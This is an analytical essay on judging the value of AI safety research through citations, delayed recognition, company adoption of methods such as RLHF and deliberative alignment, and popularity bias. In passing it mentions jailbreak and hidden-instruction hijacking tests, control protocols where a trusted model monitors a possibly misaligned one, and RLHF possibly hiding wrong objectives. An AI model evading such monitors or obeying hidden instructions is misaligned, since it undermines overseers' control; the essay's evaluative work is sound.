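Some papers go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly gather many citations. Citation researchers call them sleeping beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers, using a score that doesn't depend on an arbitrary minimum length of sleep. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they divide the shortfall below the line by that year's citations, or by one if the paper had none. The score is the sum of these results.

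A paper with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations in successive years stays on the line, so it scores 0. A paper with 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 scores 0 + 4 + 9 + 6.5 + 0 = 19.5. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing principal component analysis, now a standard method for simplifying data, scores 3,978. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

Ke and colleagues say that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, whereas *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare and says that well-cited papers commonly get most of their credit within three to five years. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ke and colleagues also found that the vast majority of papers score low on delayed recognition, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Earlier work by van Raan, summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and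 Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that the chance of a deeply neglected paper ever becoming widely cited falls rapidly as the years pass.

The Pearson example is weak evidence that a neglected safety paper will eventually be recognized, because a list of sleeping beauties (papers that become widely cited after long neglect) leaves out every paper that stayed neglected.

Late readers often come from other fields. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. An evaluator who looks for uses of an old alignment paper only among alignment researchers could easily miss that people in computer security have started using it.

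Shorter delays are a bigger problem in practice because they affect unusual work in general. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied about a million articles from 2001. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. About 11% of papers made any new combination. Papers in the top 1% of their field for novelty were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year onward. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

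Novel papers are probably cited late partly because researchers committed to an established approach may resist a new one, and those who like it need time to learn how to build on it. These papers also tended to do best outside their own fields, where readers take longer to find them. They appeared in less prominent journals too, with impact factors (average recent citations per article) 18% lower for the most novel group.

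Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of being among the top 1% most cited over 14 years. That raises the chance from roughly 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100, so nearly all highly novel papers still don't reach the top 1%. Novelty is a reason to wait longer before concluding that a paper has failed, but only a weak reason to expect it to succeed. This measure of novelty also suits AI safety poorly because it depends on the journals a paper cites, and a forum post with a completely new idea may cite none.

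### From research to practice

Practical use often takes longer than citation. People frequently say that new medical evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris and colleagues traced the number to three estimates that measured different things, so their agreement is mostly coincidence. One added up separate studies of the steps between original research and use in practice. Another followed advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers, which spanned 13 to 21 years. The third covered the path from drug discovery to sale and gave a range of 10 to 17 years.

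The averages also cover very different histories. A review of the evidence on clot-dissolving drugs took six years to lead to a standard recommendation for treating heart attacks. Meanwhile, doctors had widely used another drug, lidocaine, preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. As with the invented probe, early adoption did not show that the evidence was good.

Outside medicine, the wait can be shorter. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate of seven years from academic research to commercial product in manufacturing. In AI, learning from human feedback took about five years to move from games and robotics (2017) to the language model InstructGPT (2022), judging by the papers cited in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025). *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how a crisis could also shorten the wait, from 17 years to 17 months.

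Most of these estimates start from a success and work backwards, so they don't show how much research never reaches practice. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study that instead followed 101 papers forwards from publication. The papers appeared in top basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, and all clearly promised a major medical use. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. By 2006, five were in licensed use and one was in wide use. After two decades, lack of time probably no longer explained why most of the others were not in use.

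How far back a study looks can also affect its answer. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to the research behind them, mostly over the previous two decades, and credited almost nothing to undirected basic science. TRACES, a 1968 study for the National Science Foundation, traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, over a much longer period. It classed about 70% of the key events as research with no practical mission, much of it done 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The two studies chose different technologies, and the foundation funds basic research, so the difference in period doesn't explain the whole difference in results. But because Hindsight mostly covered the previous 20 years, it was unlikely to find contributions from 30 years back.

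Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, recommend recording dated events on overlapping tracks instead of a single lag, since research on a treatment often continues after doctors start using it. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible events to 11, including the start of a key study, its main publication and the first routine use. For a safety method, an evaluator could record when the first version became public, when an outsider first ran it, when somebody first reimplemented it and when a company first relied on it. These dates help to show where a method is stuck. If nobody has reimplemented it after two years, a funder can pay someone to do so. If three teams have reimplemented it but no company uses it, more replications are unlikely to help.

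### Choosing a citation window

A citation window is the fixed period after publication in which an evaluator counts citations. Evaluators usually have to decide sooner than they would like. Suppose a three-year grant comes up for renewal in month 30. A paper the team published in month 12 would be 18 months old and, with the values in the worked example, would have about 8 of its eventual 51.5 citations. A paper published in month 24 would have about 1. The funder would have almost no citation evidence to use, however good the papers were.

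A comparison should count citations over the same length of time for every paper and exclude papers that haven't been out that long. The best starting point is the first public version, because counting from formal publication gives a paper that circulated for a year as a preprint an extra year to collect citations.

The right length for a counting window depends on how soon someone could have put the work to real use. For software, or for a training method that others can test on a benchmark, two years is often long enough to see whether outsiders use it. For an unfamiliar idea, three years is a particularly bad choice, because Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers pulled ahead in citations only from the fourth year. They recommend using several windows. Counting at both two and five years is a reasonable compromise for safety research, although five years is a long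 time in AI and still too short for some moderately novel work.

Citation counts over a short window are least misleading when the papers being compared are of the same kind. In the citation formula, if two papers share the same μ and σ, the one with more citations after a year will also have more in the end. Real counts are noisier, but comparing two interpretability tools after two years is much safer than comparing one of them with a conceptual paper.

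Prizes, retroactive payments and a funder's review of whether its selection process picks good projects can be delayed until citations and later use accumulate. Decisions about what a team should build on next quarter, or whether to release an AI system that depends on a particular safeguard, have to be made sooner. An AI system could forecast future citations in time, but the forecast would only be a guess about later use. For urgent decisions, it makes more sense to pay an independent team to reimplement the method and try to break it, which can supply evidence that later use might eventually have provided. A company that wants to replace its human reviewers with the probe next month should test it on confident lies now, because the paper that reports the flaw may be two years away.

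## Tracing adoption by AI companies

Citations rarely show whether a company uses a safety result, so outsiders have to infer this from what companies choose to release.

### Where companies disclose what they use

The most detailed source is usually the system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A card is good evidence that the company ran a particular test on a particular model, but it usually contains much less about training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has several sets of results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but its section on data and training is a few short paragraphs and names no specific safety method. OpenAI ran those jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards that protect the product, so the scores don't show how well the whole product resists attack. OpenAI revised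 the card several times within a month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test, so an evaluator should note which version a figure comes from.

Safety frameworks are company policies on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies had promised to publish a framework and twelve had done so. Only nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and only eight give conditions for halting development, so a count of twelve adopters overstates how far the full idea has spread. A framework shows what a company has committed to but not whether its staff follow it, and all twelve policies allow for later changes.

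Some companies also publish a specification of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If an idea from safety research appears there, the company has at least accepted it as a goal. The specification doesn't show how well the models meet that goal, and staff may work from a different text. OpenAI, for example, turns the Model Spec's principles into separate safety policy provisions for teenage users.

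A product announcement can directly tie a method to a named product and a date. For example, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions", which rewards safe, helpful answers instead of judging only whether the model refused. But announcements are partly advertising, and companies seldom announce that they have stopped using a method.

Statements by staff can explain why a company chose a method or what it tried first, but they are the least reliable source. People who invented a method have reason to remember it as important, and confidentiality agreements may keep their colleagues from disagreeing in public.

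Outside investigators with access to a company's internal records and staff provide better evidence, because they can check whether a safeguard is running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate incidents in which misconfigured security tests had connected its models to the open internet. METR could read transcripts and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks and covered only these incidents.

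### Where the company got the method

After confirming that a company uses a method, the evaluator still has to ask whether the company took it from the research under review. The best evidence is a citation that names the work as the source of the method, rather than one in a list of related papers. A missing citation is weak evidence that the method came from elsewhere, because the company may add credit later. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company added a note two days after release about the Center for AI Safety's contribution to one evaluation.

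If there is no citation, the next step is to check whether the company hired any of the authors before it began using the method. Hiring is a common route to adoption because people bring practical knowledge that isn't in the paper. It also makes the adoption less independent, since the authors may have argued for their own work. The record should note any such hire, just as it separates self-citations from other citations.

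The company may also have developed the method independently, and dates can sometimes settle this. In the o1 system card of 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) described models that reason about its safety policies before answering, but it didn't publish the training method until 20 December. If an outside team had published a similar idea that November, its members might have wrongly believed that OpenAI adopted it from them. If the dates allow either explanation, shared details are more informative than a shared general idea. Two teams can easily both think of having a model read the rules, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual parameter value by chance.

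Where none of this settles the matter, the evaluator can record an adoption of the approach without crediting the particular paper.

### Learning from human feedback

The safety method whose adoption is best documented is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, and a poor one can teach the system to score well without doing what people wanted.

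In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with one learned from people's choices. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices using the formula

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

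where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. If R₁ is one point higher than R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices people made, while the system practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can. With between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, this worked on video games and simulated robots. About an hour of feedback taught one simulated robot to do a backflip.

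Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said they did the research to help with concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives other than ours, and to let reinforcement learning handle more kinds of tasks. They also wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning. Some of the credit for what followed therefore belongs to those earlier papers, which few people outside the field have heard of.

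In 2019 and 2020, researchers used the method to train language models to summarise text. OpenAI then used it to train models to follow instructions in general (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and to rank the model's answers. They trained GPT-3 on the examples and a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. They called the result InstructGPT.

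OpenAI first offered a model called InstructGPT in January 2021, but according to Ouyang and colleagues, the early versions had learned only from written examples, with no reinforcement learning. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. That was four years and seven months after the 2017 paper, and more than a month before the InstructGPT paper came out in March. A footnote says that the models customers received were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. The announcement therefore establishes that OpenAI adopted learning from human feedback, but not that it used the exact method in the paper.

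InstructGPT can be traced unusually clearly to the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". OpenAI described the launch of InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in its product, and the 2017 paper is the first reference listed in the announcement. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both that paper and the InstructGPT paper. Leike was at DeepMind in 2017 and was co-leading OpenAI's alignment team by 2022.

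RLHF then spread through the industry. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, released in late 2022. In a 2025 review of technical safety research, Arb Research found that teams at most AI companies were training models by optimising their outputs, a broader category that includes RLHF, and estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents were working on this. Some of the spread was not fully independent, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have all employed people who helped to develop the method. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, went on to lead Anthropic. Use by companies with no such connection is better evidence that the method works for others.

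### Did RLHF make AI safer or just more useful?

People who think the adoption showed value for safety can cite measurements by Ouyang and colleagues. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a standard test and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it did not significantly reduce bias. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano adds the longer-term argument that many proposals for supervising more capable systems also involve training on costly human judgements, so researchers needed to get the simple version working before they could study where it fails.

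The same experiments can also be read as evidence that companies adopted RLHF for commercial reasons. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the full-sized GPT-3. A company with no interest in safety would have wanted that improvement. AE Studio, a firm that does alignment research, argues in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* that the major companies use RLHF because competition requires it. AE Studio wants public funding for this kind of research and has an interest in showing that safety is commercially valuable, but the contractors' preferences make its argument plausible.

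Some critics go further and think RLHF increased the danger. OpenAI itself warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compares its effect to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replies that the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF, or something equally good, in any case. If so, the early research deserves both less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making the models safer.

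Commercial motives better explain why OpenAI adopted RLHF. They were reason enough to use it, so its adoption adds little to what the tests already showed about safety. Those tests covered faults seen in 2022 models, such as invented facts and insults. The 2017 concern about systems with the wrong objectives is harder to test, and RLHF could even hide the problem because it rewards whatever people approve of.

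### Deliberative alignment and outside tests

The adoption of a method can be well documented at first and then become hard to follow, as with a more recent example. In older approaches, a company uses its written safety rules to label good and bad answers, and the model must infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the model the rules directly. OpenAI gives a reasoning model requests with the relevant rules and collects answers in which the reasoning refers to those rules. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as scored by a reward model that is given the rules.

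OpenAI reported using deliberative alignment on its o-series models and named the method in the o3-mini system card of 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Later that year, it built on the method in GPT-5's safe-completion training. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as before. By September 2026, in the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote only that reasoning helps models follow its policies. OpenAI may still use deliberative alignment, or it may have replaced it or merged it into something else. Since OpenAI invented the method, even the documented uses show only that the company thought its own work worth using.

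Evaluation tools offer more independent evidence, because companies often report results on tests that outsiders built. OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on StrongREJECT, an outside benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, and its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cites the benchmark again. Gray Swan, a security company, tests whether attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the web pages or files it reads. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports working with Gray Swan, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Two competitors choosing the same outside test is decent evidence that specialists find it useful.

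A mention of outside testing in a system card is weak evidence that anything depends on the results. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's external testing was consistent with this. METR's work supported a conclusion that Anthropic had other grounds for, and nobody outside the company can tell what would have happened if METR's findings had disagreed. A case in which a bad test result delayed a release would be much stronger evidence, and would belong in the top grade of uses, reliance in a real system.

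Companies can also drop a useful test from their system cards once models score too close to the maximum for it to be informative. OpenAI stopped reporting two older tests for hidden instructions for this reason.

### Why good work goes unused and weak work gets used

AI companies may pass over a good safety method because it makes a model worse at something customers want. The first version of InstructGPT's training lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI said such losses make adoption less likely, and largely removed them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. An outside team with a promising method couldn't have made the same fix without access to that data.

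Other methods are expensive to run or hard to fit into existing systems. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A smaller company might consider this worthwhile but be unable to afford it.

Companies may also prefer to do the work themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that developers want to build their own safety evaluations so that they can shape them. This can be harmless, since staff know technical details that outsiders don't, but a company could also design a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. The law can also discourage adoption, because a company that studies how its models might deceive people may find it harder to argue in court that it didn't know about the danger.

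Companies sometimes use a method without disclosing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence against attacks may help attackers, and that publishing anything that improves a model helps competitors. An apparent lack of adoption is therefore weaker evidence against a defence than against an interpretability method, which companies can discuss with little risk.

AI companies may adopt weak safety research because it is easy to use or makes their models look good. A simple benchmark may take an afternoon to run and produce an impressive score for the launch announcement. Paying outsiders to design the tests only partly solves this, because they may get more business if their tests are easy. Regulation can also spread a practice regardless of its merits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they define and assess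 dangerous abilities. Once such a law applies, a company's publication of a framework is mostly evidence that it is complying with the law.

An evaluator can allow for these motives by asking how likely adoption would have been if the method did nothing for safety. Suppose a method improves the product and initially seems to have a 50% chance of reducing risk. Companies might adopt it 80% of the time if it reduces risk and 70% of the time if it doesn't. Learning that they adopted it would then raise the probability that it reduces risk from 50% to only 53%. For an expensive method that does nothing for the product, the adoption rates might be 20% and 2%. Adoption would then raise the probability from 50% to 91%, while a failure to adopt would lower it only to 45%. These invented rates illustrate why OpenAI's costly monitoring is better evidence than its use of RLHF that the company believes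 a method reduces risk, provided that no regulator or publicity motive explains the expense.

### Which safety research suits companies

Delaney and colleagues offer some help in estimating these motives. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into the category that fitted best. They then judged whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful.

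| Approach | Papers | Reasons for or against company interest |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and allows higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators and support claims of safety |
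| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable, though some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Slow and speculative |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave) | 1 | May alarm the public and create legal liability |
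| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Failures are hard to blame on any one company |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Adds little to usefulness, and no known regulation asks for it |

The top four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers, and all four offer companies some benefit besides safety. This fits the idea that business motives steer the research, but the authors relied on their own judgment of those motives. One company's preferences can also matter a great deal. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and its researchers pioneered model organisms despite the disincentives.

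The counts also measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they use. Robustness research is probably undercounted because companies keep some of it secret. The count of zero for interacting AI systems is partly due to the search method, which missed relevant DeepMind papers because, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain reluctant to pursue research on model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design, and suggested that governments, charities and universities might have to support this work. If they are right, low adoption by companies is weak evidence of the quality of research in those areas, and an evaluator should give more weight to whether academics and government testers use it.

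They were more optimistic about control, which they thought companies would adopt if outside researchers showed that it worked. In one of its main techniques, a trusted model checks the work of a more capable model that might be misaligned. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, which serves a similar purpose, was running across the company's tool-using products by September 2026. A count of company papers in July 2024 would have shown no uptake of control research.

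## Separating value from popularity and fashion

Researchers and companies can only use work they have heard of. A famous author or a popular topic brings a paper more readers regardless of its merits, so any widely used paper owes some of its use to publicity. An evaluator has to estimate how much.

### How an early lead grows

Sociologists have studied cumulative advantage since the 1960s. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton used interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty.

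Cumulative advantage starts with a shortage of reading time. Merton cited a finding that any one chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers who have to choose tend to pick names they know, so a well-known author's paper gets more readers and more early citations, which attract further ones. The author's reputation also brings better facilities for the next project. This makes the effect hard to correct for, because undeserved recognition can lead to work that really is better.

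Chance alone can start the process. Suppose two papers are equally good and each of 60 later authors cites one of them. If the authors choose independently, as if tossing a coin, the chance that one paper gets at least three times as many citations as the other is less than 1 in 7,000. Now suppose instead that an author's chance of picking a paper is proportional to its citations so far plus one. The first author is equally likely to pick either paper, but the second is twice as likely to pick the one the first chose. Under this rule, every split from 60–0 to 0–60 is equally likely, and the chance of a lead of at least three to one is about 52%. An evaluator who saw a 48–12 split would naturally but wrongly conclude that the first paper was better.

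Pairs of equally good papers are rare. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* describes two papers that the biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back. The paper that listed Hubby first received about 310 citations, and the one that listed Lewontin first received about 525. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater fame among the population geneticists who read the papers. But Hubby's paper described a method, and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it to natural populations. Those results may have interested more of the papers' readers than the method did.

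Observing cumulative advantage directly would require rerunning history several times with the same papers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Each person chose songs to listen to, rated them and could download them for free. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

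They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group without counts. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger in the second run. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

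*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion didn't hold for the market as a whole.

If papers behave like songs, a very high citation count is some evidence that a paper isn't among the worst, but a middling count is little evidence of quality. The comparison fits passing mentions better than heavier use, because listening to a bad song does no harm, while building on a faulty method sets a team back. Counting only serious uses still doesn't fully separate value from popularity, though. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) proposes that researchers may discover famous papers early enough to build on them, and obscure ones too late to do more than mention them. A good method from an unknown team might then have few serious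 users because few people knew about it in time.

### How a busy topic raises every count

Fashion affects the citation counts of whole topics. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on each of two topics in 2024. In 2025 they publish another 100 on the first topic and 300 on the second, and every new paper cites ten of the 2024 papers on its topic. The 2024 papers then average 10 citations on the first topic and 30 on the second, even if they are equally good.

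Sjögårde and Didegah (2021), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, measured this effect for journal papers from 2015 in eight disciplines. They divided each topic's average yearly output in 2016–2018 by its output in 2013–2015, so a topic that stayed the same size scores 1 and one that doubled scores 2. They allowed for each paper's journal and its number of authors and references. An increase of 1 in the growth score multiplied the odds of a paper having more than three citations by between 1.68 (in political science) and 3.0 (in psychology). In computational science it multiplied them by 1.86, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The study left out conference papers, where much AI research appears, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

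Some papers earn this advantage because they open up a topic and so help cause its growth. Sjögårde and Didegah point out that only a few early papers can have done this, but ordinary papers that joined the topic early also benefit.

Parts of AI safety have grown very fast. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 250,000 papers about large language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. A paper on jailbreaks from early 2023 could be cited by many more later papers than an equally good paper on a topic that didn't grow as fast.

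### Famous authors and large companies in AI safety

Chu and colleagues also asked what the most used safety benchmarks have in common. They found 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024 on jailbreaks, hallucination (models making things up) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in what a model reads). For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics. Two researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, spending at most four hours on setup and debugging, and kept the better of their two results.

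Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) had code that ran without changes. Four had no public code repository, so the share among the 27 that did was about 44%. The testers got another nine working by fixing them. They sometimes repaired the same fault in quite different ways, so papers that report using the same benchmark may not have run quite the same test.

Chu and colleagues measured a benchmark's adoption by its citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. This measures uptake in papers and doesn't show whether anyone used the benchmark on a real system. Citations per day had a strong rank correlation (0.71) with the fame of the benchmark's best-known author. They measured fame by the h-index, which is 20 for a researcher with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. One successful benchmark can raise an author's h-index by at most one, so the correlation doesn't come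 only from counting the benchmark's own citations twice.

Benchmarks with working code had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code. But citations didn't correlate significantly with code quality, measured by automatic checks of style and maintainability and by how actively the authors maintained the code. Famous authors didn't write measurably better code either.

These results are weaker evidence against citations than they may seem, because well-written code can still implement a test that measures the wrong thing, and Chu and colleagues did not measure scientific quality. With only 27 repositories, they could also easily have missed a moderate correlation. The study does show that a benchmark's citation record is a poor guide to how well its code is written, which matters to anyone who plans to build on that code.

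Safety research from large AI companies is also more likely to be highly cited. In a 2026 dataset of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, work with at least one author from a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) made up 36.3% of the items with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones, meaning the top quarter by citations per year. About 30% of the labs' items were therefore highly cited, compared with 16% of the others.

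The true gap may be smaller, because 112 of the 521 items have no citation counts in the dataset and so couldn't qualify as highly cited. Forum posts are the most likely to lack counts, and people outside the labs may write more of them. In the extreme case, where outsiders wrote all 112, the comparison would be 30% with 26%.

Chu and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that benchmarks with industry authors were cited more. Both findings can be true, because a real difference might not show up in a comparison of 31 benchmarks, and "industry" includes many firms less famous than the frontier labs.

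In a much larger study of AI as a whole, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers that acknowledged company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

They also report that 12% of the company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups. These percentages are harder to interpret because they match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the citation threshold differs by group. It was 570 citations for company-funded papers but 893 for papers with other funding. The medians are the safer comparison, though they don't adjust for topic or age. Funding type had a correlation of only 0.133 with citations, so it predicts little about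 any single paper.

### Do the best-known researchers do better work?

All of these patterns could also arise if citations tracked the value of the work. Famous researchers may have become famous by doing good work, and they can choose among the best students. Large labs have more computing power and early access to strong models. Chu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the fame of the authors they studied attracted attention or reflected better work.

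Runnable code is a merit, because people can't use a benchmark that doesn't run. If working code brings citations, those citations reflect usefulness to other researchers. Gnewuch and Ruas similarly suggest that company-funded papers do well partly because companies release tools and datasets that everybody needs, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch.

The dataset of 521 contributions gives this reading some support. Stronger models materially improved the research, or were essential to it, in 36% of all scored items but in 55% of the highly cited ones. Testing a safety method on strong models makes the result more relevant to the systems people rely on. The labels are rough, since a language model assigned them and exactly matched a human reader on only five of the ten papers the human checked. The pattern also fits the popularity reading, because the labs with the strongest models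 are also the most famous.

Better data could separate the two readings, most directly by holding the work fixed and changing only the publicity. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) examined papers that had each appeared in two journals and found that the copy in the higher-impact journal generally attracted more citations. Since the papers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. However, duplicates are unusual and may not be typical of other papers.

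Preprints offer more evidence of how journals affect citations, because a journal can't affect a paper's citations before publishing it. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) started from about 727,000 preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics, that later appeared in journals. Traag found that high-impact journals picked preprints that were already attracting more citations, and that publication then raised the citation rate further. Traag estimates that one condensed-matter paper, which had about 200 citations after appearing in *Nature*, would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed a preprint, but warns that such estimates are very uncertain. Researchers could apply the same method to safety preprints by comparing their citation rates before and after a large lab or a famous researcher publicised them.

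Changes in an author's fame can also help separate a paper's value from its popularity. *Status drives how we cite* cites earlier work in biomedicine that found that prestigious awards increase a scientist's citations. If citations also rise for papers published before the award, better work can't explain that rise. In AI safety, an evaluator could check whether citations to a researcher's old papers rise after the researcher joins a frontier lab.

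None of these comparisons measures quality. To measure it, experts could score papers with the authors' names removed, and independent teams could try to replicate a random sample. If papers by famous and unknown authors scored the same and replicated equally often, but the famous authors' papers had twice the citations, the extra citations would be due to popularity. If the famous authors' papers scored higher and replicated more often, they would deserve at least some of their lead in citations. A forum or newsletter could also run the closest research equivalent of the music experiment by randomly choosing which of several equally rated papers to feature.

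### Correcting for popularity

Without such data, an evaluator can adjust the counts. Each adjustment removes some popularity, but it can also remove real merit.

| Correction | What it removes | Merit it may also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on topic | The extra citers in a busy topic | Credit for opening up a topic or choosing an important one |
| Matching on date | Extra time to collect citations | Some of the credit for being first |
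| Matching on venue | Readers that a prestigious journal or conference brings | Reviewers' success in picking sound papers |
| Matching on author record | Readers that a famous name brings | The skill that made the author famous |
| Difference-in-differences | Fixed differences between papers, and trends they share | Merit that people recognised at the same time as the event under study |
| Discounting the authors' own circle | Citations from loyalty or familiarity | Serious tests by the few teams able to run them |

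Matching compares a paper only with others that resemble it in chosen respects. It extends the normalised citation score, which adjusts only for subject and age. Suppose the paper on the hypothetical lie-detecting probe has 60 citations, and papers on the same topic from the same year average 30. The probe paper then has twice the expected number. If its authors are famous, and papers by equally famous authors on that topic average 50, it has only 1.2 times the expected number. The lower figure is fairer if fame merely brought the paper readers, and the higher one is fairer if the authors are famous for doing better work. The evaluator should report both, since the truth is probably somewhere between them.

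The evaluator should match papers on their authors' records as they stood before publication. A successful paper can make its authors famous, so matching on their later fame would penalize the paper for its own success.

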